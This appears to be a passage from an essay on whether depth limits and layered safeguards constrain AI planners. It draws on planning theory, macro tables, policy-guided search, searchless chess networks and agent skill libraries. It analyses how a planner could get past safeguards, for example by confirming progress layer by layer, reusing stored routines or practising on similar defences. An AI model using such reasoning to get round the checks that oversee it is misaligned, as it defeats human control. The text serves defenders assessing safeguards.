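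If the planner can confirm each layer separately, a seventh lock adds only 10,000 sequences to the search, whereas it multiplies the flat search by 10,000. The planner's work then grows linearly with the number of layers, as the defender's does.

How often the planner can confirm its progress then matters more than how many steps there are:

| The planner can confirm progress after | Sequences to examine |
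|---|---|
| every lock | $6 \times 10^4$ |
| every second lock | $3 \times 10^8$ |
| every third lock | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| the sixth lock only | $10^{24}$ |

The route has 24 steps in every row. A budget of $10^8$ is more than enough if the planner gets an answer at every lock, but too small if it gets one only at every second lock.

Search effort adds up in this way only when work on one part doesn't undo work on another. Allen and colleagues show what happens otherwise with a suitcase lock, a puzzle much like the six locks. The lock has a row of dials, each action turns a fixed subset of them, and the planner always knows how many dials are wrong. Suppose each dial has two positions. If each action turns a single dial, the number of wrong dials is exactly the distance to the solution, and a greedy search of a lock with $n$ dials examines at most $n^2$ positions. If each action turns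 all the dials but one, that number is no guide, and the search may need $n \cdot 2^n$ positions. For 20 dials that is 400 against about 21 million (author's arithmetic). Between these extremes, the measured effort grew roughly exponentially with the number of dials each action turned.

When someone says that a system gets no useful feedback from the safeguards, a reviewer should ask what the system can observe. An error message that changes after the system gets past one layer could be enough to let it search the layers one at a time, so that the numbers of attempts for each layer add rather than multiply.

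### From exponential to linear search

Hierarchical planners are designed to create this additive structure themselves. An early one was ABSTRIPS, which Earl Sacerdoti described in 1974. It gave each condition required for an action a number for how critical it was. It first planned with only the most critical conditions, then restored the less critical ones level by level, inserting actions wherever the plan no longer worked.

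A planner for a robot that moves boxes between rooms can leave doors to a later level, because the robot can open them when it gets there. But Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, points out that if the goal is for a certain door to be shut, that door can't be left to a later level. His program ALPINE therefore builds a new hierarchy for each problem from the problem's definition alone. This took 0.3 to 4.5 seconds of computing time in the domains he tested.

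Korf (1987) and Knoblock (1991) worked out how much search such a hierarchy could save. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) summarises their finding that a single agent's search can fall from exponential to linear.

The model in Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, makes the reason easy to follow. Suppose a solution at one level leaves gaps, and that filling each gap takes $g$ actions. One gap then costs about $b^g$ to search. There is one gap at the top level, $g$ at the next, $g^2$ at the one below, and so on. With $t$ levels, the finished plan has $N = g^t$ steps, and the total cost is

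$$b^g\left(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{t-1}\right) = b^g \, \frac{N-1}{g-1}.$$

Since $b$ and $g$ are fixed, this grows in proportion to $N$. With ten choices and gaps of three actions, a 27-step plan requires searching 13,000 sequences, and an 81-step plan requires about three times as many, 40,000 (author's arithmetic).

Montgomery and Durfee extend this to several agents filling in different parts at once, so that search time grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. That would help a group of agents work within a limit on elapsed time. It wouldn't help them work within a limit on the total number of positions they examine (author's inference).

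The linear result depends on strong assumptions. The gaps have to stay small, because searching a single gap nearly as long as the whole route would take nearly $b^N$ operations. They also have to be independent. If $r$ of them interact, the planner has to solve them together, which takes about $b^{rg}$ operations. This happens in the puzzle when the planner can confirm only every second or third lock. Finally, the planner must be able to fill in every outline it makes without going back to choose another.

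Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, tested hierarchical planning in a domain that satisfied all his assumptions and in others that did not strictly satisfy them. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, call these assumptions very strong and doubt that many real applications meet them. But safeguards may meet some of them rather well, because engineers like to build independent layers with clear boundaries, and these properties keep the gaps small and separate.

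The saving also depends on accepting any plan that works, not just the shortest. Valtorta (2018) shows that when a planner forms its abstractions by ignoring constraints, searching through them does not in itself reduce the work of finding the shortest plan. This limit gives a defender little protection, because a route past the safeguards can do harm without being the shortest.

### Outlines that fail when filled in

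A detail that an outline leaves out can make the outline unworkable. Someone who plans a drive through three cities may discover that the only bridge between two of them is closed. Bacchus and Yang say that a hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every outline. They found this property uncommon in practice. In their experiments with ABSTRIPS and a related planner, abstraction made search more efficient only where the planner could fill in most outlines, and elsewhere it sometimes slowed planning.

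ALPINE guarantees a weaker property that Knoblock calls ordered monotonicity, which means that filling in an outline never undoes what the outline has already achieved. In the puzzle, this corresponds to the rule that an open lock stays open, but the next lock may still be impossible to open.

To measure the effect on search, Bacchus and Yang replaced the yes-or-no property with a probability $p$ that the planner can fill in a given outline at the next level down. Search stays linear when $p$ is close to 1 or close to 0. When $p$ is close to 0, this is likely because bad outlines fail almost at once, so the planner spends little effort on each. Search becomes much larger at intermediate values of $p$, where many outlines survive for several levels before they fail. The expected effort may even be somewhat higher there than without abstraction.

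How much a defender gains from failed outlines depends on whether the search is compared with a flat search or with a fixed budget. In the puzzle with feedback at every lock, filling in an outline takes at most 60,000 sequences. More than $10^{19}$ outlines would have to fail before abstraction took more work than a flat search, but a budget of $10^8$ positions would run out after about 1,666 failures. If a system has a tight search budget, safeguards that make plausible outlines fail late could help the defender more than extra steps would.

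A hierarchy can lengthen both the search and the plan even if every outline works. Backstrom and Jonsson constructed a family of problems, one for each even number $n$, in which the shortest solution has $n$ steps. They compared two hierarchies that differ only in the order in which they consider pairs of details. The planner finds the $n$-step solution after a linear amount of search with one hierarchy, but with the other its search grows exponentially and it returns a plan of $2^{n/2+1} - 2$ steps. For $n = 24$, that is 8,190 steps instead of 24 (author's arithmetic). Both ALPINE and Bacchus and Yang's improved version of it may produce either hierarchy. An ordinary planner with a suitable rule of thumb solves the whole family in polynomial time.

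These problems were constructed to prove a point, and nothing suggests that typical problems are as hard to search. But they show that we can't assume a planner's search takes little computation because the planner is hierarchical, any more than we can infer safety from a step count.

### The difficulty of choosing the best library

*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) proves that two problems of choosing subroutines, called options, are NP-hard, even when every action has only one possible outcome. The first is to find the smallest set of options with which a planner finishes within a given number of rounds of updating. The second is to find the set of a given size that needs the fewest rounds. NP-hard means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one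 exists. The result seems to support the hope that good subroutines are too hard to find.

Their proof uses the set cover problem, which is to choose as few groups as possible from many overlapping groups so that every item is in at least one. An option that jumps to the goal helps all the states close to its starting point, so choosing the fewest options that together help every state is the same kind of task. Jinnai and colleagues also showed that even getting close to the smallest set is hard. Their approximate methods take more computation than solving the original problem, so their use is to judge other methods.

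This proof helps a defender less than it seems to, because it concerns the best library and a planner needs only one that is good enough. Botea and colleagues found theirs by counting how often each macro appeared in solutions to easy problems. They say they made no effort to tune this method, yet it reduced some searches by a factor of a thousand.

The hardness also comes from serving many starting points or tasks with a few options. Wan and Sutton point out that for a single task the best option is the entire solution. In the puzzle, that would be one subroutine that opens all six locks. A planner that had it would make one decision among eleven choices.

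## Find out which subroutines and learned patterns the planner already has

If a planner has one subroutine that opens all six locks, someone or something has already found those 24 steps. A depth limit or search budget doesn't count that earlier search, which may have taken months of computation on other machines, or anything a model learned in training. So a reviewer who knows the limit also has to find out which subroutines and learned patterns the planner had before the limit applied.

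### Korf's macro table

Korf (1985) showed in *Macro-Operators* how much stored work can help a planner. His main example was Rubik's Cube, which has about $4 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements. He estimated that brute-force search at a million twists a second would take 700,000 years on average to solve one scrambled cube.

The usual shortcuts don't work on the cube either. One is to reach a series of subgoals without undoing earlier ones, but a player who has put some pieces in place generally has to move them again to place the others. Another is to follow a score meant to measure progress. Korf tried four plausible scores on the smaller 2x2x2 cube, where a computer can work out the true distance from every arrangement to the solution. The average distance is 8.76 moves, and the average among arrangements with the same score was nearly always within 10 per cent of that. The arrangements that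 scored closest to the solved cube were farther from it than average.

A long route with no useful sign of progress may not stop a planner that already has the right subroutines. Korf's Macro Problem Solver solves Rubik's Cube without any search because it has a table of macro-operators (fixed sequences of moves).

The Eight Puzzle is a simpler case. Eight numbered tiles slide around a 3x3 frame with one empty square, and the goal is to have tiles 1 to 8 running clockwise from the top left corner with the empty square in the centre. The program places the empty square first, then tile 1, tile 2 and so on. Its table has a column for each of these pieces and a row for each square where the piece might be. Each entry is a macro that moves the piece from that square to its goal square and leaves the pieces from earlier columns in place. The macro can leave later pieces anywhere, since the program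 hasn't placed them yet.

A macro may disturb finished pieces as long as it restores them. When the empty square and tile 1 are in place and tile 2 is in the bottom left corner, the macro has ten moves. The second move pushes tile 1 out of its corner, the ninth brings it back, and the tenth puts tile 2 beside it. A planner that checked its progress after every move would find itself worse off than at the start for most of the sequence, and might abandon the macro. The Macro Problem Solver runs the whole macro as one action, so the positions in between don't matter.

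To solve a puzzle, the program finds the empty square, looks up the macro for that position and runs it. It then does the same for tiles 1 through 6 in turn, after which the last two tiles must also be in place. One of Korf's examples takes seven look-ups and 32 moves (author's count), and in two of the look-ups the tile is already in place.

Korf (1983) prints the full table for the 3x3x3 cube in *Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators*. Each row stands for a position and an orientation of one small piece. The table has 18 columns, for eleven edge pieces and seven corner pieces, so a solution takes 18 look-ups, counting one per column.

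| Puzzle | Arrangements | Macros in the table | Look-ups per solution | Average moves per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 181,440 | 35 | 7 | 39.78 |
| 2x2x2 cube | 3,674,160 | 75 | 6 | 27.00 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | about $10^{13}$ | 119 | 14 | 139.40 |
| 3x3x3 cube | about $4 \times 10^{19}$ | 238 | 18 | 86.38 |

The longest macro for the 3x3x3 cube has 14 moves. The solutions are longer than the shortest possible but compare well with people's. In an informal survey, ten people who could solve the cube averaged 125 moves.

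The table can be so small because it needs only about one macro for each place each piece can be in. A puzzle with $n$ pieces, each of which can be in $k$ places, has up to $k^n$ arrangements but needs only about $kn$ macros.

A depth limit of eight, like the six-lock puzzle's, wouldn't stop this program, even though it makes eighteen look-ups. Each look-up depends only on where the pieces are now, so the program can run one macro, check the cube again and run the next without ever comparing two possible futures. A reviewer who estimates the decision count therefore also has to ask how many of those decisions the planner must make in advance, which is one for a planner with a complete table.

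### The cost of building the table

Korf's learning program starts from the solved puzzle and tries sequences of moves. After each sequence, it goes through the pieces in the chosen order and counts how many are still in place before the first one that isn't. This count gives the column of the table, and running the sequence backwards gives the row. A single search can therefore fill the whole table.

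Another trick halves the depth of this search. If two sequences displace the first few pieces in the same way, running one forwards and then the other backwards puts those pieces back. For the 3x3x3 cube, this method found all but seven of the 238 macros, and Korf's program made the rest by joining macros it already had. The whole process took less than 15 minutes on a VAX-11/780, a computer from the 1970s.

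Korf's analysis shows that learning the whole table takes about as long as solving one scrambled puzzle without it. The comparison is with a program that uses the same subgoals in the same order and can also search from both ends, not with the 700,000-year brute-force search. Once the table is learned, each later solution takes almost no work.

Whether this learning is worth the effort depends on how many similar problems there are. As Korf explains in the thesis, a program can spread that effort over many problems only if they share some structure. Safeguards may well do so, because organisations tend to install the same products in many places. A reviewer should therefore ask both how much a system may search when it meets the real safeguards and whether it could have practised on identical or closely similar ones (author's inference).

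Not every problem has a macro table. Korf proved that one exists if the pieces can be ordered so that a move's effect on each piece depends only on that piece and the ones before it. Whether this holds can depend on the description of the problem. In the Eight Puzzle, it holds if the description lists where each tile is, but not if it lists which tile is on each square. So a reviewer who finds no structure in one description of a route can't conclude that the route has none.

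Changing the goal may not help much either. A macro table leads to only one final arrangement, but if every move can be reversed, the program can still reach a different one. It first solves for the table's arrangement, then finds the moves that lead from the new goal to that arrangement and runs them backwards. This roughly doubles the number of moves and requires no new table.

### The probability a planner gives the route

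Much of what a modern system has learned can't be read from a table. A neural network may have no stored routine for a lock and still strongly favour the right next step. A policy, like the one inside an option, gives each possible next step a probability, and the probability of a whole route is the product of its steps' probabilities.

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, worked out how much search a policy can save. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, examines sequences in order of length divided by probability, lowest first. (A search that looked only at probability could follow an endless chain of fairly likely steps and never try anything else.) If a successful route has length $d$ and the policy gives it probability $\pi$, the search examines at most

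$$\frac{d}{\pi}$$

positions before it reaches a goal.

To prove this, let $c$ be the lowest value of $d/\pi$ among the successful routes. When the search reaches the route with this value, every branch it has followed has a length of at most $c$ times its probability. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so the branches' lengths add up to at most $c$. No branch has more positions than its length, so the search has examined at most $c$ positions.

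The table applies this bound to several routes (author's arithmetic).

| Decisions on the route | Probability of the right choice | Positions examined, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 24 primitive steps | 0.1 each, which is no guidance | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 24 primitive steps | 0.5 each | $4.0 \times 10^8$ |
| 24 primitive steps | 0.9 each | about 300 |
| 240 primitive steps | 0.99 each | about 2,700 |
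| 24 primitive steps | 0.9 each, except one at one in a million | $2.7 \times 10^8$ |
| 24 primitive steps | 0.9 each, except two at one in a million | $2.4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 6 subroutines | 0.9 each | about 11 |

A route of 240 familiar steps takes less search than a route of 24 steps with one unfamiliar step. A single step with a probability of one in a million lowers the route's probability as much as 131 steps with a probability of 0.9 each. A designer who adds a layer should therefore ask how unfamiliar its steps are to the planner, since this matters more than the number of steps.

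The bound is only an upper limit, so a designer can't use it to prove that a search will fail. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives a tighter version, which adds up $1/\pi$ for every position along the route, where $\pi$ is the probability of getting that far. For 24 steps with a probability of 0.9 each, it gives about 116 positions instead of 300. If one of those steps has a probability of one in a million instead, it gives about 104 million if that step comes first and about 11 million if it comes last (author's arithmetic). A planner with the budget of $10^8$ from the six-lock puzzle is therefore certain to find the route if the one-in-a-million step comes last. The simpler bound of $2.7 \times 10^8$ exceeds that budget, so it doesn't guarantee this.

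There may also be more than one successful route. The 2018 paper gives a second bound, for a planner that repeatedly draws whole sequences at random from its policy. On average, this planner examines no more positions than $d$ divided by the combined probability of all successful routes of length up to $d$. For a single 24-step route with a probability of one in a million, the bound is 24 million positions, and for a thousand such routes it is 24,000 (author's arithmetic). A reviewer who has measured only the best-known route may greatly overestimate how many positions the planner needs to examine.

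The reviewer can sometimes measure these probabilities by putting the system in the situation just before a step and counting how often it takes that step, or by reading the probability directly if the model provides it. But rare steps need many samples. If a step doesn't appear in 1,000 independent samples, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent confidence rule. With one step at 0.3 per cent and 23 others at 0.9, the first bound is only about 90,000 positions. To show that a step's probability is below one in a million, the reviewer would need about three million samples in which it never occurs (author's arithmetic). A statement that "the model never did this in testing" should therefore include the number of tests.

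### Midpoints that the planner can recognise

A policy that is poor over a whole route can still be good enough between recognisable points along it. Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that has two choices at each of 100 levels and a single solution at the bottom. Without help, a search may have to examine about $2^{100}$ positions. Suppose 1,000 positions at level 50 have a mark that the planner can recognise on reaching them, and the solution lies below one of them. The planner can find all the marked positions first and then search below each one. This takes about $1001 \times 2^{51}$ steps, or roughly $2 \times 10^{18}$ instead of $10^{30}$, even though 999 of the marks are misleading.

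Levin tree search can't use such marks. The 2024 paper therefore introduces a version called root-LTS, which in effect starts a new search from every position it reaches and divides its effort among these searches according to a weight for each starting point. If Levin tree search takes time $T$, then root-LTS with $q$ well-chosen starting points takes time proportional to $q\sqrt[q]{T}$ in the best case. For the six locks, where $T$ is about $10^{24}$ and $q$ is 6, that expression equals 60,000 (author's arithmetic), the same as for a planner that can tell when each lock opens.

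*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for automatically setting the weights, which somebody previously had to supply. One method groups positions by how closely they connect to one another. Entering a new room or picking up a key tends to lead into a new group, and the search then puts more effort there. A second method uses a learned estimate of the distance to the goal. The paper reports that these methods work in complex environments where earlier planners, which had to generate explicit subgoals, fail.

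Removing every message that says "layer passed" may therefore leave the midpoints in place. If passing a layer opens up a new set of positions, a planner of this kind could notice the change by itself (author's inference). These results assume that actions have predictable effects and that the planner can go back and try another branch, as it can in a simulator but perhaps not in a live system.

### Chess with the search taken away

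Chess gives the clearest measurements of how much ability a program keeps when it cannot search. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15 billion or so evaluations would have taken a single machine 8,864 days (about 24 years). They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the highest, without examining the moves that could follow.

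The network reached an Elo rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, but only 2299 against other programs. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the available points in their games. The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for the version of Stockfish that had judged the moves. Fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them by remembering the position.

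The network did have some help from search. In clearly winning positions it sometimes switched between several winning plans, because it couldn't tell a win in three moves from a win in five. When its five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99 per cent, Ruoss and colleagues checked those predictions with Stockfish and played its choice of move. They also say that their network doesn't fully match Stockfish, and that scaling up further may not close the gap.

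The same paper compares two other systems, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search, which comes close to testing what a search limit does. Each system has a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that scores positions, and normally combines the two in a tree search.

| System | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 search simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
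| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These Elo ratings come from one tournament. Without search, even the better of each system's two networks was more than 400 points weaker than the same system with search, and would score less than a tenth of the points against it (author's arithmetic). Limiting search therefore weakens play. But Leela's value network without search still played almost as well as AlphaZero with search, so how well a system plays under a search limit depends heavily on its earlier training.

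Searchless chess has improved since then. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network trained to imitate Leela Chess Zero, which also works inside the full engine. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call it the strongest searchless network and train it further through self-play, with no search at any stage. In about two thousand training steps, its accuracy on positions with a forced checkmate in four moves rose from 77 to 81 per cent.

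Miłosz and colleagues prefer not to call any of these networks a grandmaster, although others do. The strongest engines still use search. The networks' ratings come from fast online games or from matches between programs, and nobody has tested the networks at the slower pace of serious tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the only other record against a person, in which the network won all five games against a player rated a little over 2100.

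In 71 per cent of the puzzles that the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice. The extra training enabled the network to solve some of these puzzles, but it recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. Miłosz and colleagues explain that this kind of training reinforces only moves that the network tries. A step that a system almost never takes is therefore hard to learn from practice, as well as hard to find by search, unless someone shows it an example.

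The same weakness appears with unfamiliar starting positions. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but keeps nearly all the rules of ordinary chess. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the network from Ruoss and colleagues plays at a rating of 2750 in ordinary chess but falls towards amateur level in Chess960.

### Skills that agents save for themselves

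An agent built on a language model can have both learned patterns in the model and a library of subroutines outside it. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, made such libraries widely known. Its language model writes short programs for tasks, and when a program works, the agent saves it with a description. For a new task, the agent retrieves a few saved programs whose descriptions seem relevant, and the model can call them in its next program. When Voyager's developers removed the library, the agent tended to stop making progress in the later stages of the game.

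An agent like Voyager adds to its library during use. Voyager's language model never changes, so testing the model alone would miss everything the agent has saved. A reviewer needs to know when someone last looked at the library and whether the agent can add to it without approval.

Saved skills can also call each other. If the simplest skills each consist of four primitive steps, and each higher-level skill calls four skills from the level below, then choosing one third-level skill covers 64 primitive steps (author's arithmetic). Because the agent retrieves only a few skills at a time, it largely avoids the extra search that a large library would cause.

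A reviewer can measure how much a library contributes by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, and recording the success rate and the number of decisions. It helps to add a third condition with skills written by people. If those skills help much more than the agent's own, someone giving the agent a good library is a bigger risk than the agent building one itself. The test tasks must be new to the agent, because otherwise a good result may only mean that the library already contained the answers.

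The comparison still leaves out what the model has learned apart from any library. A skill can also move from the library into the model if developers train the model on records of successful runs. Deleting the saved file would then no longer remove the skill. Osogami's agent similarly learns to produce in one step a sequence it first found by search.

### Search or habits inside the network

AI safety researchers disagree about what a network learns during training. Some think a sufficiently capable network contains general-purpose search, an internal procedure that can take almost any goal, consider possible sequences of actions and choose one that works. They point out that one such procedure is a more compact way to handle many tasks than a separate rule for each. Others think a network mostly contains a very large number of specialised heuristics, each of which recognises a kind of situation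 and suggests what usually works there. Many such rules together can look like planning from the outside.

Chess provides some evidence for both. Miłosz and colleagues cite a study of Leela's networks that found signs of learned look-ahead, in which the network represents good moves it could make later. In another study they cite, a smaller, related network often worked out a puzzle's winning move in its middle layers, but the last layer replaced it with a safer one. That study's researchers could reverse this in most of these cases by intervening in the network's internal activity. So a system may have computed a route that it doesn't choose, and a test based only on its choices would underestimate the system.

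Ruoss and colleagues found that deeper networks generally played better, up to about 16 layers. They suggest that a network might use successive layers for successive steps of a calculation, as a search would need. However, a general search that worked from the rules should cope with a new starting position, so the fall in strength in Chess960 is hard to explain if the network mainly runs one. Look-ahead that works only in familiar kinds of position would fit all of these findings (author's reading), though chess networks may not be typical of language models.

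A depth limit on the explicit search is more effective if the network has learned only heuristics. The planner could still take familiar steps without searching, but it would need the explicit search, where the limit applies, to combine steps in an unfamiliar way. If the network contains general-purpose search, it can also work out unfamiliar routes internally, where the limit doesn't apply. A list of its learned routines would then be a poor guide to what it can do.

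Internal search would still be limited, because a network does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs. The chess network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* has only 15 layers, so a single run can't include a long chain of dependent steps. A language model can get around this by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, since each token gives it another run. A cap on tokens would therefore limit internal search more effectively than a cap on tree depth (author's inference).

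A reviewer can test a particular system without settling the dispute. Following the chess comparison, the reviewer can keep the rules of a harmless practice task the same, rearrange its parts and measure how much worse the system does. A large drop suggests that the system relies on familiar patterns, in which case a depth limit combined with an unusual arrangement of safeguards may work for a while. The system would have to be tested again after any further training, because the arrangement may have become familiar.

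## Test whether the route has structure that can be compressed

A stored routine shortens a route only if it covers part of that route, and it helps most when that part recurs. The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. That is far more moves than any limit discussed so far, but the solution is so repetitive that a short description covers all of it.

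### A million moves from 57 subroutines

To move three disks from peg A to peg C, the player can think in three parts:

1. Move the two smaller disks from A to B.
2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the two smaller disks from B to C.

The first part is a small Tower of Hanoi. The smallest disk goes to C, the middle one to B, and then the smallest one to B. The third part works the same way, with the smallest disk going to A, the middle one to C, and then the smallest one to C. That makes seven moves in all.

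The pattern holds for any number of disks. To move 20, the player moves 19 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the 19 back on top. A library needs one subroutine for each size of stack and each pair of starting and finishing pegs. With 20 sizes and six pairs, that is 120 subroutines. Each has at most three parts, and together they describe every transfer of up to 20 disks. A single transfer of all 20 uses only 57 of them (author's count).

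In that transfer, the ten smallest disks travel together 1,024 times, making 1,023 moves each time, but they repeat only three different journeys. Short routes have less repetition to compress. The three-disk solution uses six subroutines to describe seven moves, which saves little (author's arithmetic).

### How a planner can find the repetition

Someone who already knows the trick can write down the 120 subroutines. In *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning*, Jonsson (2009) showed that a program can also find such subroutines quickly for certain kinds of problem, even when the finished plan is exponentially long.

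In his main class of problems, changing one feature of the situation, such as the position of a disk, may require other features to have certain values. These dependencies never run in a circle and, once redundant links are removed, they form a tree in which every branch leads to one final feature. The program works towards that feature. At each stage it lists the situations that a later action or the goal will require, finds the shortest way from one to another, and stores the result as a macro. At the next stage it treats each macro as a single action.

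In the Tower of Hanoi, 19 disks can be arranged on three pegs in more than a billion ways. But the 20th disk can move only when the other 19 are all on the same peg, so only three of those arrangements allow it to move. The program therefore stores nine macros for each disk, one for each pair of starting and ending arrangements, including three empty ones for when the two are the same. The search for each new disk is no bigger than the search for the one before.

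Jonsson proved that his program always finds a shortest plan for problems in this class if any plan exists. He also proved that it runs in polynomial time for several subclasses, including the Tower of Hanoi, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds only if the program may give its answer as nested macros, because writing out every move would take exponential time. In his experiments, the program solved the puzzle with 20 disks in 84 milliseconds, using 57 of the 172 macros it had generated, and with 60 disks in 701 milliseconds. Carrying out the 60-disk solution at a million moves a second would take more than 36,000 years (author's arithmetic).

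A second experiment is closer to a row of similar safeguards. A robot had to carry balls through a maze of 967 rooms, which took about 300 steps per ball. A related program found a plan for one ball in about 1.5 seconds and a plan of about 300,000 steps for 1,000 balls in 2.9 seconds. The second plan was a thousand times as long but took less than twice as long to find, because the program worked out the way through the maze only once.

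The explanation is partly repetition and partly that few of the intermediate situations matter later. In Korf's macro table, for example, one macro serves every arrangement with a given piece in a given place. When many intermediate situations matter, Jonsson's program can need exponential time too. So for each layer of safeguards, a reviewer should ask how many different conditions an agent could leave it in, and whether the next layer responds differently to each. If a layer can only be open or shut, the planner can treat it as a separate small problem (author's inference).

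### Long plans without a short description

Not every long plan can be compressed like this. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, asked whether long plans always have short descriptions, and found that in general we should not expect it. (This is Peter Jonsson, not the Anders Jonsson of the macro result.)

Their first argument counts the plans for a counter that goes up one step at a time and has two buttons, either of which advances it. A 20-bit counter takes 1,048,575 presses to reach its maximum, the same as the number of moves for 20 disks. Since either button works at every press, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}575}$ successful plans, and specifying one of them takes 1,048,575 bits. As the counter gets larger, the share of plans with a short description falls towards zero. This proof needs no unproved assumption. But it is about arbitrary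 plans, and a planner needs only one that works, such as "always press the left button", which is very short.

The harder question is whether every solvable problem has at least one plan with a short description. Here the proofs depend on two assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved:

- **P is not equal to NP.** Some puzzles have solutions that are quick to check but, in the worst case, slow to find.
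- **The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.** Theorists arrange problems on a ladder of difficulty, where each rung adds another layer of "is there a move such that, for every reply…". The assumption is that the ladder keeps going up and does not stop at some rung where all further problems are equally hard.

Under the first assumption, no single method can quickly produce the steps of a plan one after another for every solvable planning problem. To prove this, Bäckström and Jonsson turned logic puzzles into planning problems. The first step of each plan must indicate whether the puzzle has a solution, and the remaining steps must prove that answer correct. A method that quickly produced the first step would therefore quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

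Under the second assumption, some solvable problems have no plan that a reasonably small set of nested macros can describe. The proof uses a problem whose plan must record, at known positions, whether each logic puzzle of a given size has a solution. Nested macros make it quick to look up any single step of a long plan, so a small set of them would give a compact way to find the answer to any puzzle of that size. If this were possible for every size, the ladder would collapse.

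They draw a similar conclusion about libraries. No moderate amount of added information about a domain, whether macros, abstractions or other hints, can make planning quick for every starting point and goal in every domain. They allow that hints about a particular problem may still help.

These results show that even a clever planner cannot always shorten a long route. They are of limited help to a defender because they guarantee only that incompressible problems exist, not that the route past a given set of safeguards is one of them. They also concern plans that are enormously longer than the description of the problem. The route in the six-lock puzzle has 24 steps with ten choices each, so about 80 bits, or ten bytes, are enough to record it even if every step is random (author's arithmetic). Random codes make a route hard to work out, but they don't make it hard to store for anyone who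 has obtained it.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public argument about language models in 2025 concerned the same difference between a long answer and a short description of it. In June, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested so-called reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers explained the rules and asked for the complete list of moves. The models could not use tools, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked each move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

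Accuracy fell as the number of disks grew, reaching almost zero at around eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves. The first mistake usually came early, at around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Giving the models the recursive method in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it, made no real difference. As the number of disks neared the point where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their allowance left.

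Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. The reply argued that the test mistook a limit on output length for a limit on reasoning. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens leave room for only 12 or 13 disks, and some models had written that they were cutting the list short. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, each using under 5,000 tokens. The full list would have had 32,767 moves and taken about 330,000 tokens (author's arithmetic). Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics.

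The reply also found a clear error in the River Crossing test. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve, and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. They dropped the impossible cases and pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, even though the three-pair solution has only 11 moves. They also argued that lack of space couldn't explain mistakes made a tenth or a fifth of the way through a list. Random sampling wasn't the cause either, because one model's accuracy still collapsed at eight disks when it always chose the most likely next token. They said that letting a model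 write a program would reveal little about its reasoning, because standard solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the training data.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent replication, supported each side on one point. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but it still began to fail at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

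| Task | Moves in the solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, 3 pairs (Shojaee and colleagues) | 11 | models mostly failed |
| Checker Jumping, 4 checkers of each colour (Shojaee and colleagues) | 24 | accuracy collapsed |
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks (Shojaee and colleagues) | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always right |
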